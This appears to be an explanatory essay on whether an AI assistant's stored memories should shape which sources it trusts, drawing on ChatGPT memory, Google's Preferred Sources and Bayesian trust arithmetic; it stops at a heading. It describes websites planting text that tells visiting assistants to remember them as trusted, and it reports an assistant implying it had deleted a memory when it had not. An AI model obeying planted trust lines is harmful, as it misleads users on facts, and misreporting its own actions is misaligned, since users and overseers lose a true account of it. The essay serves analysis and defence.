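# Should an AI Assistant's Stored Memories Change Which Sources It Trusts?

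## What it means for memory to change which sources an assistant trusts

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The model does not learn from its conversations as it has them, so early assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next. A user who had explained a food allergy on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. With persistent memory, software around the model stores information from one conversation and adds some of it to the text that the model reads before it answers in later ones.

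Assistants now also search the web, open documents and take results from other programs, and what they find often conflicts. The answer then depends on which sources the assistant consulted and how much weight it gave each one. Memory can affect both. An assistant might remember that its user likes short answers, or that its user strongly trusts a particular health website. People disagree about whether the second kind of memory should affect what the assistant presents as true.

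*Source trust* means how much a source's claims influence the assistant's answer. The term describes behavior, whether or not a program can have attitudes. *Reliability* is the probability that what a source says on a given kind of question is true. A site may be reliable on drug doses but not on nutrition. Trust is well placed when it follows reliability, and most problems arise because many other things can also raise or lower trust.

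### Where an assistant's trust comes from

Other influences shape which sources an assistant trusts before memory does. Training leaves a model with leanings toward some named sources. The developer who builds a product on the model then adds standing instructions, for example to prefer official bodies on medical questions. A search engine determines which pages the model can read at all. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes its search ranking only as based on "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information".

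The conversation itself also affects what a model trusts, sometimes for absurd reasons. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a one-line hint to multiple-choice questions, telling small models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was right. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had nearly the same influence. In two of the models, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about seven or more on average.

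Unlike a hint confined to one conversation, a stored hint can come back, perhaps months later and on a question its author never had in mind. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly. They add that filtering the current prompt does not help, since the problem is already in the stored memory.

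### Memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. With saved memories, introduced in April 2024, the assistant saved details when users typed something like "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version does this on a larger scale and keeps the memories up to date, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past one.

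The move from saving notes on request to synthesizing memories in the background matters for source trust because an entry no longer shows that the user chose to store it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information it picks up in past chats, such as a passing remark about liking Thai food. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says memory can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Some of that text comes from people other than the user.

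Memory also affects web search. ChatGPT usually rewrites a user's question into one or more search queries, reads the first results, and may then send narrower queries. Since April 2025, memories have been able to shape those rewrites, as Goodwin reported in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* for the trade publication Search Engine Land. In OpenAI's example, a vegan user in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they might like, and ChatGPT rewrites the question as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

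That query is unobjectionable because it involves diet and location, not which sources to trust. But the same step could add a favored website's name to a query about blood pressure, or reword a neutral question so that the search mostly finds pages that match the user's views. The user would see the answer but not the changed query.

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) covered the introduction of "memory sources", a control that lists some of the context behind a personalized answer. The list shows where a memory came from, such as an old chat, and not the websites behind the answer. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may leave details out. Users therefore can't rely on either to learn whether memory tilted an answer toward one publisher.

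### Four kinds of stored entry

It helps to sort what a memory can hold by what it is about.

A *preference entry* records what the user likes or wants, such as short answers, vegan recipes, or no more mention of an ex-partner. A *fact about the user* describes their circumstances, for instance that they live near San Francisco or own a certain camera. A *claim about the world* is a claim that came up in the user's conversations but isn't about them, such as that a certain supplement prevents migraines. A *trust entry* records how far to believe a source. The example from here on is the stored line "treat this health site as a trusted source".

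These kinds of memory can overlap. OpenAI counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference because it affects which results are relevant, even though it looks like a fact. Similarly, "The user reads this health site every morning" is a fact about the user, but if it leads the assistant to rely on that site when two medical pages disagree, it is in practice a trust entry. Even a stored claim can affect source trust indirectly, because a page that contradicts it will look less reliable.

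An entry's effect on trust depends more on how the assistant uses it than on how it is worded. Besides sorting stored items into the familiar types (records of events, facts, preferences, learned skills), Ding and colleagues classify each by whether it works as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment to act. They also ask what permits it to influence an action, which users and tasks it applies to, and where it came from. "Treat this health site as a trusted source" could serve as evidence that the site is good, as a record of the user's taste, or as a policy for the assistant to follow. Much of the disagreement over trust entries is about which of these readings an assistant should be allowed to adopt.

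### Where an entry can act

A memory can change the part a source plays in an answer at three points.

Memory can change *which sources the assistant searches for*, most obviously when the assistant uses it to rewrite a query. This influence comes before the assistant weighs any sources, and it is easy to miss because even an assistant that judges its search results fairly cannot consider a page the search never returned.

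It can change *how heavily the assistant weighs each source* once the pages are in front of it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a simple measure for numerical questions, adapted from research on how people take advice. Take the distance between the model's answer and the average of the other sources, and divide it by the distance between the source in question and that same average:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

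Here ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the figure from the source under study and *c* is the mean of the others. Suppose three medical pages report that a supplement leads to one fewer migraine day a month, and the health site reports four fewer. The index is 0 if the assistant answers "one", following the consensus, 1 if it answers "four", following the site, and 0.5 if it answers "two and a half". If the index rises when the stored line about the health site is present and everything else stays fixed, memory has changed the weight the assistant gives that site.

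Finally, memory can change *how the assistant presents each source*: which one it cites first, whose example it borrows, and how much room it gives to a dissenting page. The presentation can change even when the assistant's conclusion doesn't. A sample instruction in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lets the assistant adapt framing and examples to the user on factual questions "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". Under a more aggressive version in the same paper, the assistant also tailors emphasis, and it drops a memory only if the memory is completely unrelated and using it would actively mislead.

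A cautious designer might tentatively call presentation the safest of these places for memory to act. It still carries a risk, because a reader who sees the trusted site in the first sentence and the contrary evidence in the last may come away with a different belief, even though the assistant's own estimate hasn't changed.

### What one line can do to an answer

The effect on weight has an exact form in the ideal case. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set out the standard rule for learning from a source that is only partly reliable, following a model by the philosopher Eric Olsson. Let *P(h)* be the probability of a claim before the source speaks, and let *r* be the source's reliability, the same whether the claim is true or false. After the source affirms the claim, Bayes' rule gives

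$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{r\,P(h)}{r\,P(h) + (1-r)\,(1-P(h))}$$

Suppose the health site affirms that the supplement prevents migraines, and the assistant gives that claim a 20% probability based on everything else it has read. Among a hundred claims like this, twenty would be true and eighty false. A site that is right 60% of the time would affirm twelve of the true claims and thirty-two of the false ones. Twelve of the forty-four claims it affirms are true, so its affirmation raises the probability from 20% to 27%. A site that is right 90% of the time would affirm eighteen true claims and eight false ones, so its affirmation raises the probability to 69%.

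In the first case the assistant should answer that the supplement probably does not work, and in the second that it probably does. The page and the rest of the evidence are the same in both cases, and only the site's assumed reliability differs. In this example, the site's statement makes the claim more likely true than false only if that reliability is above 80%.

A stored memory can also change which claim the assistant believes when sources disagree. Suppose a second site denies the claim. If both sites are right 60% of the time, they cancel out and the probability returns to 20%. If the stored line raises the first site's figure to 90% and leaves the second's unchanged, the probability becomes 60%, so the assistant now favors the claim despite its initial doubt and the second site's denial.

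The arithmetic assumes that the second site did not copy from the first and that the reliability figure applies to this kind of question, and either assumption can fail in practice. The word "trusted" also doesn't specify a percentage, so an assistant reading the memory could take it to mean 65% or 95%.

Models differ widely in how closely they follow this rule. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) came close to testing the case directly. The researchers gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. A reasoner who started from even odds and had no other information would always side with the better record, and so would reverse its choice with every swap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did this, an effect of 100 percentage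 points. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. All six could nearly always identify the source with the better record when asked, so the weak effects do not come from a failure to notice it. GPT-5.4 did respond to another kind of evidence, as its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports traced back to separate original observations or a shared one.

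Their follow-up experiment is more relevant to memory because a memory reaches the model as extra text. Restating the facts about the sources next to the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 5 to 14 in another. Presenting the facts as a ledger and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised both to about 65. A memory such as "Treat this health site as a trusted source" combines a restatement and a rule in one line. Zhang and colleagues used constructed scenarios and no memory system, so the numbers do not carry over, but they make it hard to assume that such a line would have no effect. However, a smaller Qwen model barely responded to track records under any wording.

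A line meant to *lower* trust may work less well. When Guo and colleagues told two small models how accurate the giver of a hint was, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have shifted the log-odds of the hinted answer by 5.89. The shift was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models still moved toward the hint when told that its giver's accuracy was zero, and explicit warnings not to trust the source reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. A stored "do not trust this site" would therefore be a poor safeguard in models of this size, which have only a few billion parameters, though GPT-6 Sol's clean reversals suggest that stronger models can do much better.

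Memory also affects how firmly trust holds when new evidence comes in. A site with nine correct answers out of ten and a site with ninety out of a hundred both stand at 90%, but three new mistakes lower the first to 69% and the second only to 87%. A memory that keeps the word "trusted" and drops the counts can't distinguish between them. Keeping the counts may not be enough, though. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simple coin-tossing task and measured how many new tosses it took to offset what a model had already read. Sixty-four earlier tosses should count as sixty-four, but depending on the model, they counted as 20 to 53 when written out one by one and 9 to 151 when summarized as counts of heads and tails. When the models first worked out the counts in writing, the range was 58 to 67. Coin tosses are very different from health advice,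 but a trust entry also summarizes a history, and an assistant could plausibly cling to it too long or abandon it too fast.

A memory entry about which sources to trust might also have no effect. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether 16 memory systems could recall a thousand user preferences, and whether they acted on them in situations where they mattered. The best systems acted on about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has stored a peanut allergy but still recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. There is little reason to expect assistants to apply entries about trust more reliably than entries about allergies.

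### One entry, four origins

Even if the remembered line about the health site does take effect, whether it should depends a good deal on how it got into memory.

The user may have chosen a site and told the assistant they prefer it, perhaps because their doctor recommended it or because they like its politics.

The assistant may have inferred it through a background process after the user pasted links to the site week after week. Systems can already infer ordinary preferences this way. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, given the whole conversation history, correctly recalled 81% of the preferences that users had revealed only through their behavior.

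The assistant may have good reason to trust the site, because a person or a program checked the site's past answers and found that they had turned out to be correct.

Or the site may have planted it, by placing text on a page that instructs any visiting assistant to remember the site as trustworthy.

The model can receive the same words in all four cases, particularly if the memory system rewrites conversations into short standalone facts and drops their origin. But the four cases differ greatly as evidence about reliability. A checked record bears directly on *r*. A user's endorsement bears on it to the extent that the user is a good judge of medical websites. A reading habit mostly shows what the user enjoys or finds convenient, and a planted line shows only that the people behind the site want it to be believed. An assistant that moves from 27% to 69% because of the word "trusted" is treating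 all four as checked records.

There are four main views on where judgments of this kind should come from. The first is that memory should record what users like but never which sources to believe. The second is that users are entitled to choose their sources, and an assistant should remember and honor their choice. The third is that memory should raise or lower trust only on the basis of a record of which sources have proved right. The fourth is that a body outside any one user's memory should make the judgment, so that the health site gets the same weight whoever is asking.

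## The case for letting memory hold preferences only

On the strictest view, an assistant may remember that its user is vegan, lives in San Francisco and likes short answers, but nothing in its memory may make it trust one source more than another. The line "treat this health site as a trusted source" would either not be stored or have no effect.

This general form of the view is a reconstruction, but some people have defended similar views. The philosopher Thomas Simpson did so for search engines in 2012. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012) summarizes his argument that a search engine stands in for an expert who points people to good sources, so its ranking should be a defensible judgment about relevance. In his view, people already favor information that confirms their beliefs, and results tailored to their past searches make this worse. Simpson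 advised anyone making a serious inquiry to turn personalization off.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes fact from taste. Models should draw on reliable sources for factual questions and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, but they should respect the user's taste on questions such as whether anchovy ice cream is good. Neither Simpson nor OpenAI was writing about stored trust entries, so the arguments below extend their reasoning to a new case.

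### Four arguments

One argument is about what a preference is evidence of.

- An assistant should give a source more weight only if it has evidence that the source is more likely to be right.
- That a user likes a source is evidence about the user, not about whether the source is right.
- So a stored liking should not give a source more weight.

Strictly speaking, the second premise is false, because some people like sources for being accurate. But the effect may be small. Suppose half of all health sites are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, so an unknown site is right 75% of the time on average. If a user likes 50% of the better sites they read and 40% of the worse ones, learning that they like a site should raise its expected reliability from 75% to about 77%. The increase would be larger for a user with better judgment, and it could be a decrease for one who mainly likes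 reassuring pages, but the stored line doesn't show which kind of user it describes.

Another argument concerns fairness between users.

- The true answer to a factual question, and the evidence for it, do not depend on who is asking.
- Everyone who asks should get the benefit of the best available evidence.
- So two people who ask the same factual question should get answers drawn from the same evidence.

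The Institute of Network Cultures post has a good example, although its writer is partly defending personalization. Two neighbors who know nothing about a civil rights leader search for the leader's name. One lives with a racist whose past searches have shaped the results, so that neighbor gets more pages from white supremacist groups. Neither neighbor did anything to deserve better or worse evidence. Munton (2023) gives the argument some philosophical support in *Answering machines*, holding that search engines are subject to standards of good inquiry that don't depend on their users' goals.

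One objection is that two people can type the same words and need different answers. For example, a safe dose of a painkiller depends on whether the person has kidney disease. In such cases, memory helps establish what the person is asking. In a similar example from OpenAI's guidance, a user asks for the roster of "the giants", and a memory that they follow the San Francisco baseball team settles which team they mean. Once the question is settled, this argument gives no reason to show different medical evidence to two people with the same kidney function.

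There is also an argument from security.

- Outsiders gain from planting a trust entry only if it can change which sources the assistant consults or believes.
- Under a preferences-only rule, no entry can do this.
- So outsiders would gain nothing by planting one.

Companies have already tried to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, distinguishes attacks that read a person's data from attacks that add to it or change it, and argues that current assistants lack basic controls against corrupted data. Schneier's remedy is a separate, secure data store under the user's control, not a memory that holds less. Still, while those controls are missing, a memory limited to preferences offers some protection because it has no trust entries for an attacker to exploit.

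However, the protection depends on when the rule applies. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, includes a prompt that applies something like a preferences-only rule when the system writes memories. The prompt tells the system to collect the user's tastes, background and constraints, leave out facts about the world unrelated to the user, and support each item with a verbatim quote from the user. This should exclude "This site is reliable", but it could let through "I trust this site", which is about the user and which the user might have pasted in without noticing. An attacker would only have to word the planted line as a preference. The security argument therefore holds only if the rule also applies when the assistant chooses and weighs sources.

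The remaining argument is that people can check a fresh judgment more easily than an old one.

- People can correct a judgment about a source only if they can see what it is based on.
- When an assistant judges a source afresh, the page and its competitors are there to inspect.
- A stored judgment often comes without the evidence behind it.
- So the assistant should judge sources afresh.

There is decent evidence that people have trouble overseeing stored memories. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from eighty people, in which the system had created 96% of them without an explicit instruction. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, found that 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know it had a memory bank. Users may also be unable to tell whether a memory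 has been deleted. Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes tests in which an assistant sometimes suggested that it had removed a memory and revealed only under further questioning that it had not.

All of this evidence comes from earlier versions of memory, and better engineering could fix many of the problems it shows. A judgment stored with its date, the question and the correct answer might be easier to check than a new one, since a model's explanation of why it believed a page may not be the real reason. The evidence is therefore a good argument against storing bare verdicts such as "trusted", but a weak one against storing well-documented records.

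### Three versions of the rule

"Preferences only" could mean several things, and a question about restaurants shows the differences more clearly than one about medicine.

In the broadest version, memory never affects source selection. If the user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, the assistant searches for pages and weighs them as it would for a stranger. It does the same if the user asks where to eat tonight, so it may recommend steakhouses to a vegan who doesn't mention their diet again. This is essentially Simpson's advice to turn personalization off. The Institute of Network Cultures post objects that anyone who asks whether there is a restaurant means one nearby, and that a good human informant would assume this. It proposes adding such assumptions to the query as visible terms. Google has also treated location as a special case. According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo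 study says Google search personalization perpetuating filter bubble*, the company said in 2018 that it essentially did not personalize search results, but it did not count localization as personalization.

European law requires some services to offer something like the broadest version as an option. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) explains that services in this class that use recommender systems must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. It is not yet clear whether this requirement covers using memories to rewrite a search query.

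A narrower version is that *memory may affect only how the assistant displays sources*. This is also a reconstruction, though it is close to the milder prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which allows personal framing around a shared core answer. On the migraine question, the assistant could quote the health site first because the user finds it readable, without giving it extra weight. On the restaurant question, it could move vegan places to the top of the list, but only if an unpersonalized search had found any.

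*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gives some support to the worry that display alone can sway a reader. In this study of AI-assisted decisions, an agent that tailored its case to people's personal context had more influence on what they decided, although it gave them no new evidence. Participants did not see the agent as any more trustworthy, competent or correct, so asking them whether they trusted it would not have revealed the effect. But the agent was arguing for a particular outcome, so quoting a favored site first may have less influence. One of the study's suggested safeguards is to show an unpersonalized comparison alongside the personalized case.

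The most plausible version of this view lets memory affect matters of taste but not of fact. The assistant would ignore the stored line about the health site when it answered the migraine question. For the restaurant question, it could search for vegan places in San Francisco and even favor a food critic the user likes. This fits the argument about evidence. How well a critic predicts whether this user will enjoy a meal depends partly on whether the two share tastes, so the user's liking for the critic is evidence that the critic is right about that.

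OpenAI's position is close to this version, but it makes an exception for explicit requests. A user's history can override only the weakest class of OpenAI's rules, called guidelines. The rules about objectivity and sycophancy are one level higher, and users can override them only explicitly. By that logic, a reading habit that ChatGPT has inferred should not affect which medical sources it trusts, but a direct request to rely on a particular site might.

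Users' wishes fit the distinction only loosely. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people about 60 possible questions, participants wanted personalized answers 48% of the time for subjective questions and 34% for objective ones. They wanted them 66% of the time for what to make for dinner and 41% for health questions. However, the survey asked about tailoring to characteristics such as age, gender or occupation, and someone who wants health advice suited to their age may not want it to come from their favorite website.

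Many questions also mix taste and fact. A question about a restaurant, for example, may involve both whether the food is enjoyable and whether the kitchen keeps peanuts away from other dishes. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark for the use of stored preferences, has the assistant choose whether to ignore them, let them support the task or let them dominate it. For a mixed question, an assistant following the rule would have to make that choice separately for each part. It would also have to keep a preference it had already read from affecting the factual part, which may be difficult. In research described in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a condensed user profile in memory increased models' agreeableness more than anything else tested.

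### Objections

Critics can point out that an assistant with no stored memories about which sources to trust is still not neutral, because training biases it toward some sources. A preferences-only rule does not remove these biases, and it could stop a user from recording a correction to one of them.

The best reply is that a bias is easier to find when everyone shares it. Researchers who test one model learn something about the answers all its users get, but they can't test the model with every user's memories. Bogen makes a related point, that safety evaluations usually treat a model in isolation, while the risks of personalized assistants come from the model together with the information it has accumulated. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect OpenAI's required risk assessments to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites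 sources, with the new obligations applying from January 2027. The reply seems right, but it also shows the limits of the fairness argument, since two people who get the same evidence may both get a poor selection.

Another complaint is that the rule wastes what specialists know. A neurologist may have learned over twenty years that one headache journal checks its statistics carefully and that another prints almost anything. Under the rule, the assistant forgets this after every conversation.

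A defender can reply that the neurologist is free to bring up their opinion whenever it matters, with reasons for the assistant to weigh against the other evidence. Waiting to do so may even help. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises researchers to ask their question before revealing which result or theory they favor, and then to ask the model whether and why its analysis changes. The same procedure could work for favored journals, and it would show the neurologist how much difference their opinion made. But it takes effort, and a busy doctor will sometimes forget.

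An assistant that knows more about its user will also not necessarily defer to them more. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization made models more independent of the user's beliefs when they acted as advisers, but more accommodating when they acted as peers. So the objection has some force, but it is mostly about convenience, because the specialist can still bring their knowledge into the conversation under the rule.

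The hardest case for the preferences-only rule is a source that has repeatedly been wrong. Suppose an assistant checks an air-quality feed for a user whose migraines get worse in smoke. On three days, the feed reports clean air while the city's monitors show heavy pollution. Under the rule, the assistant can't remember these errors, so the next time it checks the feed, it trusts it as much as before.

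Three errors can matter a great deal, although a defender might say they are too few. Suppose 95% of such feeds are wrong one time in twenty, and the other 5% are wrong two times in five. After three errors in three independent checks, the probability that this is one of the bad feeds rises from 5% to 96%. If a single outage caused all three errors, they count as only one, and the probability rises to about 30%. Either way, the assistant should be more careful with the feed than before.

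A better reply, that the assistant can compare the feed with the city's monitors each time, doesn't work when the monitors are down. A wrong reading then looks just like a right one, and the feed's earlier errors may be the only warning available. The user could disconnect the feed instead, but that just moves a judgment about the source from memory into the settings and loses whatever the feed gets right.

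This objection holds. The argument about liking is no reason to forget the three errors, because they are evidence about the feed, not the user. A record with the dates and both sets of readings would also meet the demand for a judgment people can check. The security argument still applies, since a competitor could try to plant false reports of errors, but that is a reason to protect the record and verify what goes into it. But if the rule allows such records, memory no longer holds only preferences.

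## The case for remembering the sources a user chooses

A preferences-only rule also excludes a user's explicit request to rely on a particular source. Suppose a user types, "I trust this health site, so rely on it from now on." Supporters of user choice think the assistant should remember the request and act on it in later conversations. Their main point is that the user should decide which sources to trust, so they don't need to claim that the site is unusually accurate.

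### Why the choice might belong to the user

Adults choose their own newspapers, doctors and textbooks without having to justify the choice. An assistant reads on a person's behalf, so it should arguably read what that person would have read. Autonomy is a convincing reason to consult the sources a user chooses, but a weaker reason to believe them, since choosing a site does not make its figures right. Autonomy also counts against quietly moving an answer toward a favored site, because that hides how the evidence stands, which people need to know to make up their own minds.

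People also know things about sources that a general search engine may miss. A nurse knows that the hospital's own manual determines which form to fill in after a medication error, even if a more famous hospital recommends another one online. A neurologist may know of a careful headache journal, and someone in a small town may know that the regional newspaper still sends a reporter to council meetings. The manual is the strongest case because it sets the hospital's procedure and so partly determines the right answer. With the journal and the newspaper, the choice is only as good as the user's knowledge, which is also narrow. Good reporting on a bridge closure is little evidence that the same paper's health column is reliable, so a good trust entry would name a subject as well as a source.

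Finally, if the user doesn't choose the sources, the companies behind the model and the search engine do. So there is no neutral result for the user's choices to spoil, but this doesn't show that the user chooses better. A search company can compare millions of pages, while a user may have picked a site without comparing it with any others.

### Google's Preferred Sources

The largest working example is Google's Preferred Sources feature, which Google renamed Favorites in December 2026. Osborn (2025) announced it for the United States and India on August 12, 2025, in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*. Users could pick sites they liked, and Google would show more articles from those sites in Top Stories, a box of news results, when they had something fresh and relevant. Other sites still appeared in the box. More than half of the early testers chose four or more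 sources.

Google began extending the feature to English-language users worldwide in December 2025 and added the remaining languages in April 2026. On May 27 it brought the feature to AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and to AI Mode, a conversational form of search that had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reports that users had chosen more than 345,000 different sources. The total in December was roughly 90,000. Each source counts once, however many people chose it.

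Loew (2026) reported in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that the count had passed 600,000 by August 20. By then, Google was offering publishers a button for their own pages that adds the site to a reader's list and returns the reader to the article. It also announced that Discover, its feed of suggested articles, would remember requests typed in the user's own words, such as a request for videos about road trips but not camping. With the button, the party asking for the user's trust is often the one that benefits from it. But the reader sees the button and clicks it, whereas hidden prompts are meant to register a site as trusted without the reader noticing.

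Google's most quoted result is that people click on a chosen source twice as often. Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* notes that Google did not explain how it measured this, or whether it accounted for what users were looking for. It is also unclear what Google compared. Its earlier statement that someone who picks a source clicks to it "twice as much on average" suggests a comparison of the same person before and after choosing, but the May announcement could be comparing chosen sites with others. Either way, people pick sites they already like, and Google then makes those sites easier to find. The doubling suggests that users get more of what they want, but it doesn't show that the chosen sites are accurate.

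When Google renamed the feature in December, it also changed what some earlier choices do. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that Google merged Preferred Sources with the separate option to follow publishers in Discover. Existing follows now carry over to AI Overviews and AI Mode automatically. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow*, quotes Google as saying that "those choices will automatically become Favorites". The argument from autonomy is weak here, because someone who followed a celebrity site for casual reading did not choose it as a source for answers.

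### What a choice changes in an AI answer

A favorite source could change the label on a link, the selection of links, or the text of the answer. Google now confirms in its documents that favorites affect labels and links, but it is unclear from the documents whether favorites also affect the text.

At first, choosing a site only added a label. Li, in *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*, reported in May that a badge appeared when a chosen site was already in the response, and that Google was working on using people's choices as a ranking signal in its AI features. Before the name change, Google told site owners only that their content "can be highlighted" in AI answers for users who had selected them. In its current guide, Google says that a chosen site's content is "more likely to appear as a supporting link".

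Whether a user's favorite source changes the text of a response depends on when it enters the process. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's account of that process. For an AI Overview, Google's system checks that the ranked search results are relevant and passes snippets from them to the model, which may also run related searches. The model writes a response based on what it found, then cites pages that support the response. The system decides which of those links to show.

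If favorites matter only when the system picks links, the answer's text stays the same. The health site would get a link on the migraine question only if it supported what the answer already claimed. But if favorites move a site up in the search results, more of its snippets reach the model and the answer can change. The phrase "supporting link" fits the first possibility better, though the second is still possible given Li's report of a planned ranking signal. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions many times from two accounts that differ in a single favorite.

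PPC Land wrote in December 2025 that users' choices override Google's assessments of news sources, which goes beyond what Google's documents show. When someone asked Google's John Mueller whether a followed site would appear despite low quality scores, he replied that it made no sense to show people spam because they followed a site, though it did help them to see more of their preferred sources. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quality Signals And Preferred Sources* called the answer ambiguous, which seems fair, but Mueller's reply does suggest that Google keeps some minimum standard whatever the user has chosen.

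The feature also only partly fits the argument from local knowledge. Users can choose a whole domain or subdomain but not a subdirectory, so a reader who trusts a newspaper's local reporting usually has to favor its health column too. Google also warns that sources without regular updates may be unavailable, so users can choose the regional newspaper but probably not the hospital manual.

### Controls in other assistants

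Google has a related control in its Gemini app, which highlights links from news outlets the user pays for. Android Authority reported that Google planned to bring this to AI Mode and AI Overviews. A subscription shows more commitment than a click, but it doesn't necessarily show trust in an outlet's reporting, since people also subscribe for other features, such as the crossword.

Other companies let users or developers restrict a search. OpenAI's deep research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many pages and writes a report with citations, lets a user name the sites it should search. Anthropic gives developers who build on its Claude models a web search tool with lists of allowed or blocked domains. Google's NotebookLM goes further by answering from documents the user supplied, so it suits the hospital manual well.

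Restricting a search to chosen sites is more drastic than adding a favorite, because contrary pages from other sites never reach the model. It is also easier to understand, since someone who asks for a report based on two named sites can expect that no others were checked. The restriction becomes more dangerous when an assistant remembers it and applies it months later to a question the user never thought of restricting.

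### Looking there first and believing what it says

"Rely on this site" can mean "look here first" or "believe what is written here". An assistant can agree to check the site first without agreeing to believe its claims.

In the earlier migraine example, three medical pages reported that a supplement leads to one fewer migraine day a month, and the health site reported four fewer. An assistant that looks at the health site first will tell the user what it found there and then read the other pages. If it gives all four pages equal weight, it will estimate 1.75 fewer days. If it has reason to think the medical pages are better, its estimate will be closer to one. An assistant that accepts the health site's figure will instead answer that the supplement leads to four fewer days.

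Under Bayes' rule, the order in which an assistant reads pages doesn't affect its conclusion, as long as the pages and the reliabilities it assigns them stay the same. Real models may not follow the rule exactly, and an early page could affect how a model interprets the rest.

The separation also fails if the favored site takes the place of other sources. If the assistant has time to read only two pages and chooses the health site and one medical page, their average is 2.5 days. The site has then moved the answer halfway from one day to four, even though the assistant trusts it no more than any other page. An instruction to "look here first" should therefore add a page to the search rather than replace one.

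The second request can also be reasonable. A user may want to know what a particular religious authority permits at dinner, or what a particular professional body recommends. The assistant can answer fully from that source as long as it attributes the answer. "According to this site, the supplement prevents four migraine days a month" is accurate even if the supplement does nothing. The problem arises when the user asks the assistant to drop "according to this site" and present the figure as its own conclusion.

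### When it is rational to defer

Still, people often do well to believe an authority without working everything out for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead them to the truth than trying to figure it out themselves. Zagzebski sees no conflict with autonomy, since people who reflect carefully on their own abilities will find good reasons to trust others.

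Zagzebski goes further, adapting Joseph Raz's work on political authority. She argues that the authority's belief should *replace* the person's other reasons for or against a claim, not just be added to them. This is called preemption, and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose a patient is right on 70% of yes-or-no medical questions, a specialist is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the specialist is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. The patient would be right 90% of the time by always deferring, but only 80% of the time by siding with their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements.

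Zagzebski's test supports some stored choices, but it does not transfer easily to an assistant because it compares the authority with what the person could work out alone. An assistant can also compare many sources that the user would never have had time to read, so a choice that was rational before the user had an assistant may no longer be rational. Suppose the user alone would be right 60% of the time, the health site 75%, and the assistant's comparison 85%. The user is sensible to prefer the site to their own guesses, but would do better with the comparison.

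If a user has good reasons to defer to a site, those are reasons for the user to believe its claims. They don't give the assistant a reason to present those claims as true unless it knows that this user judges such sites well.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected to preemption on the grounds that people who set aside all their other reasons cannot notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. A defender can reply that evidence about the authority's competence still counts, so an outrageous claim can lead someone to withdraw their trust. Either way, an assistant should keep in view the contrary evidence from the other pages it has open, because without it neither the assistant nor the user could tell when the chosen authority no longer deserves that role.

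### When the chosen site is wrong about medicine

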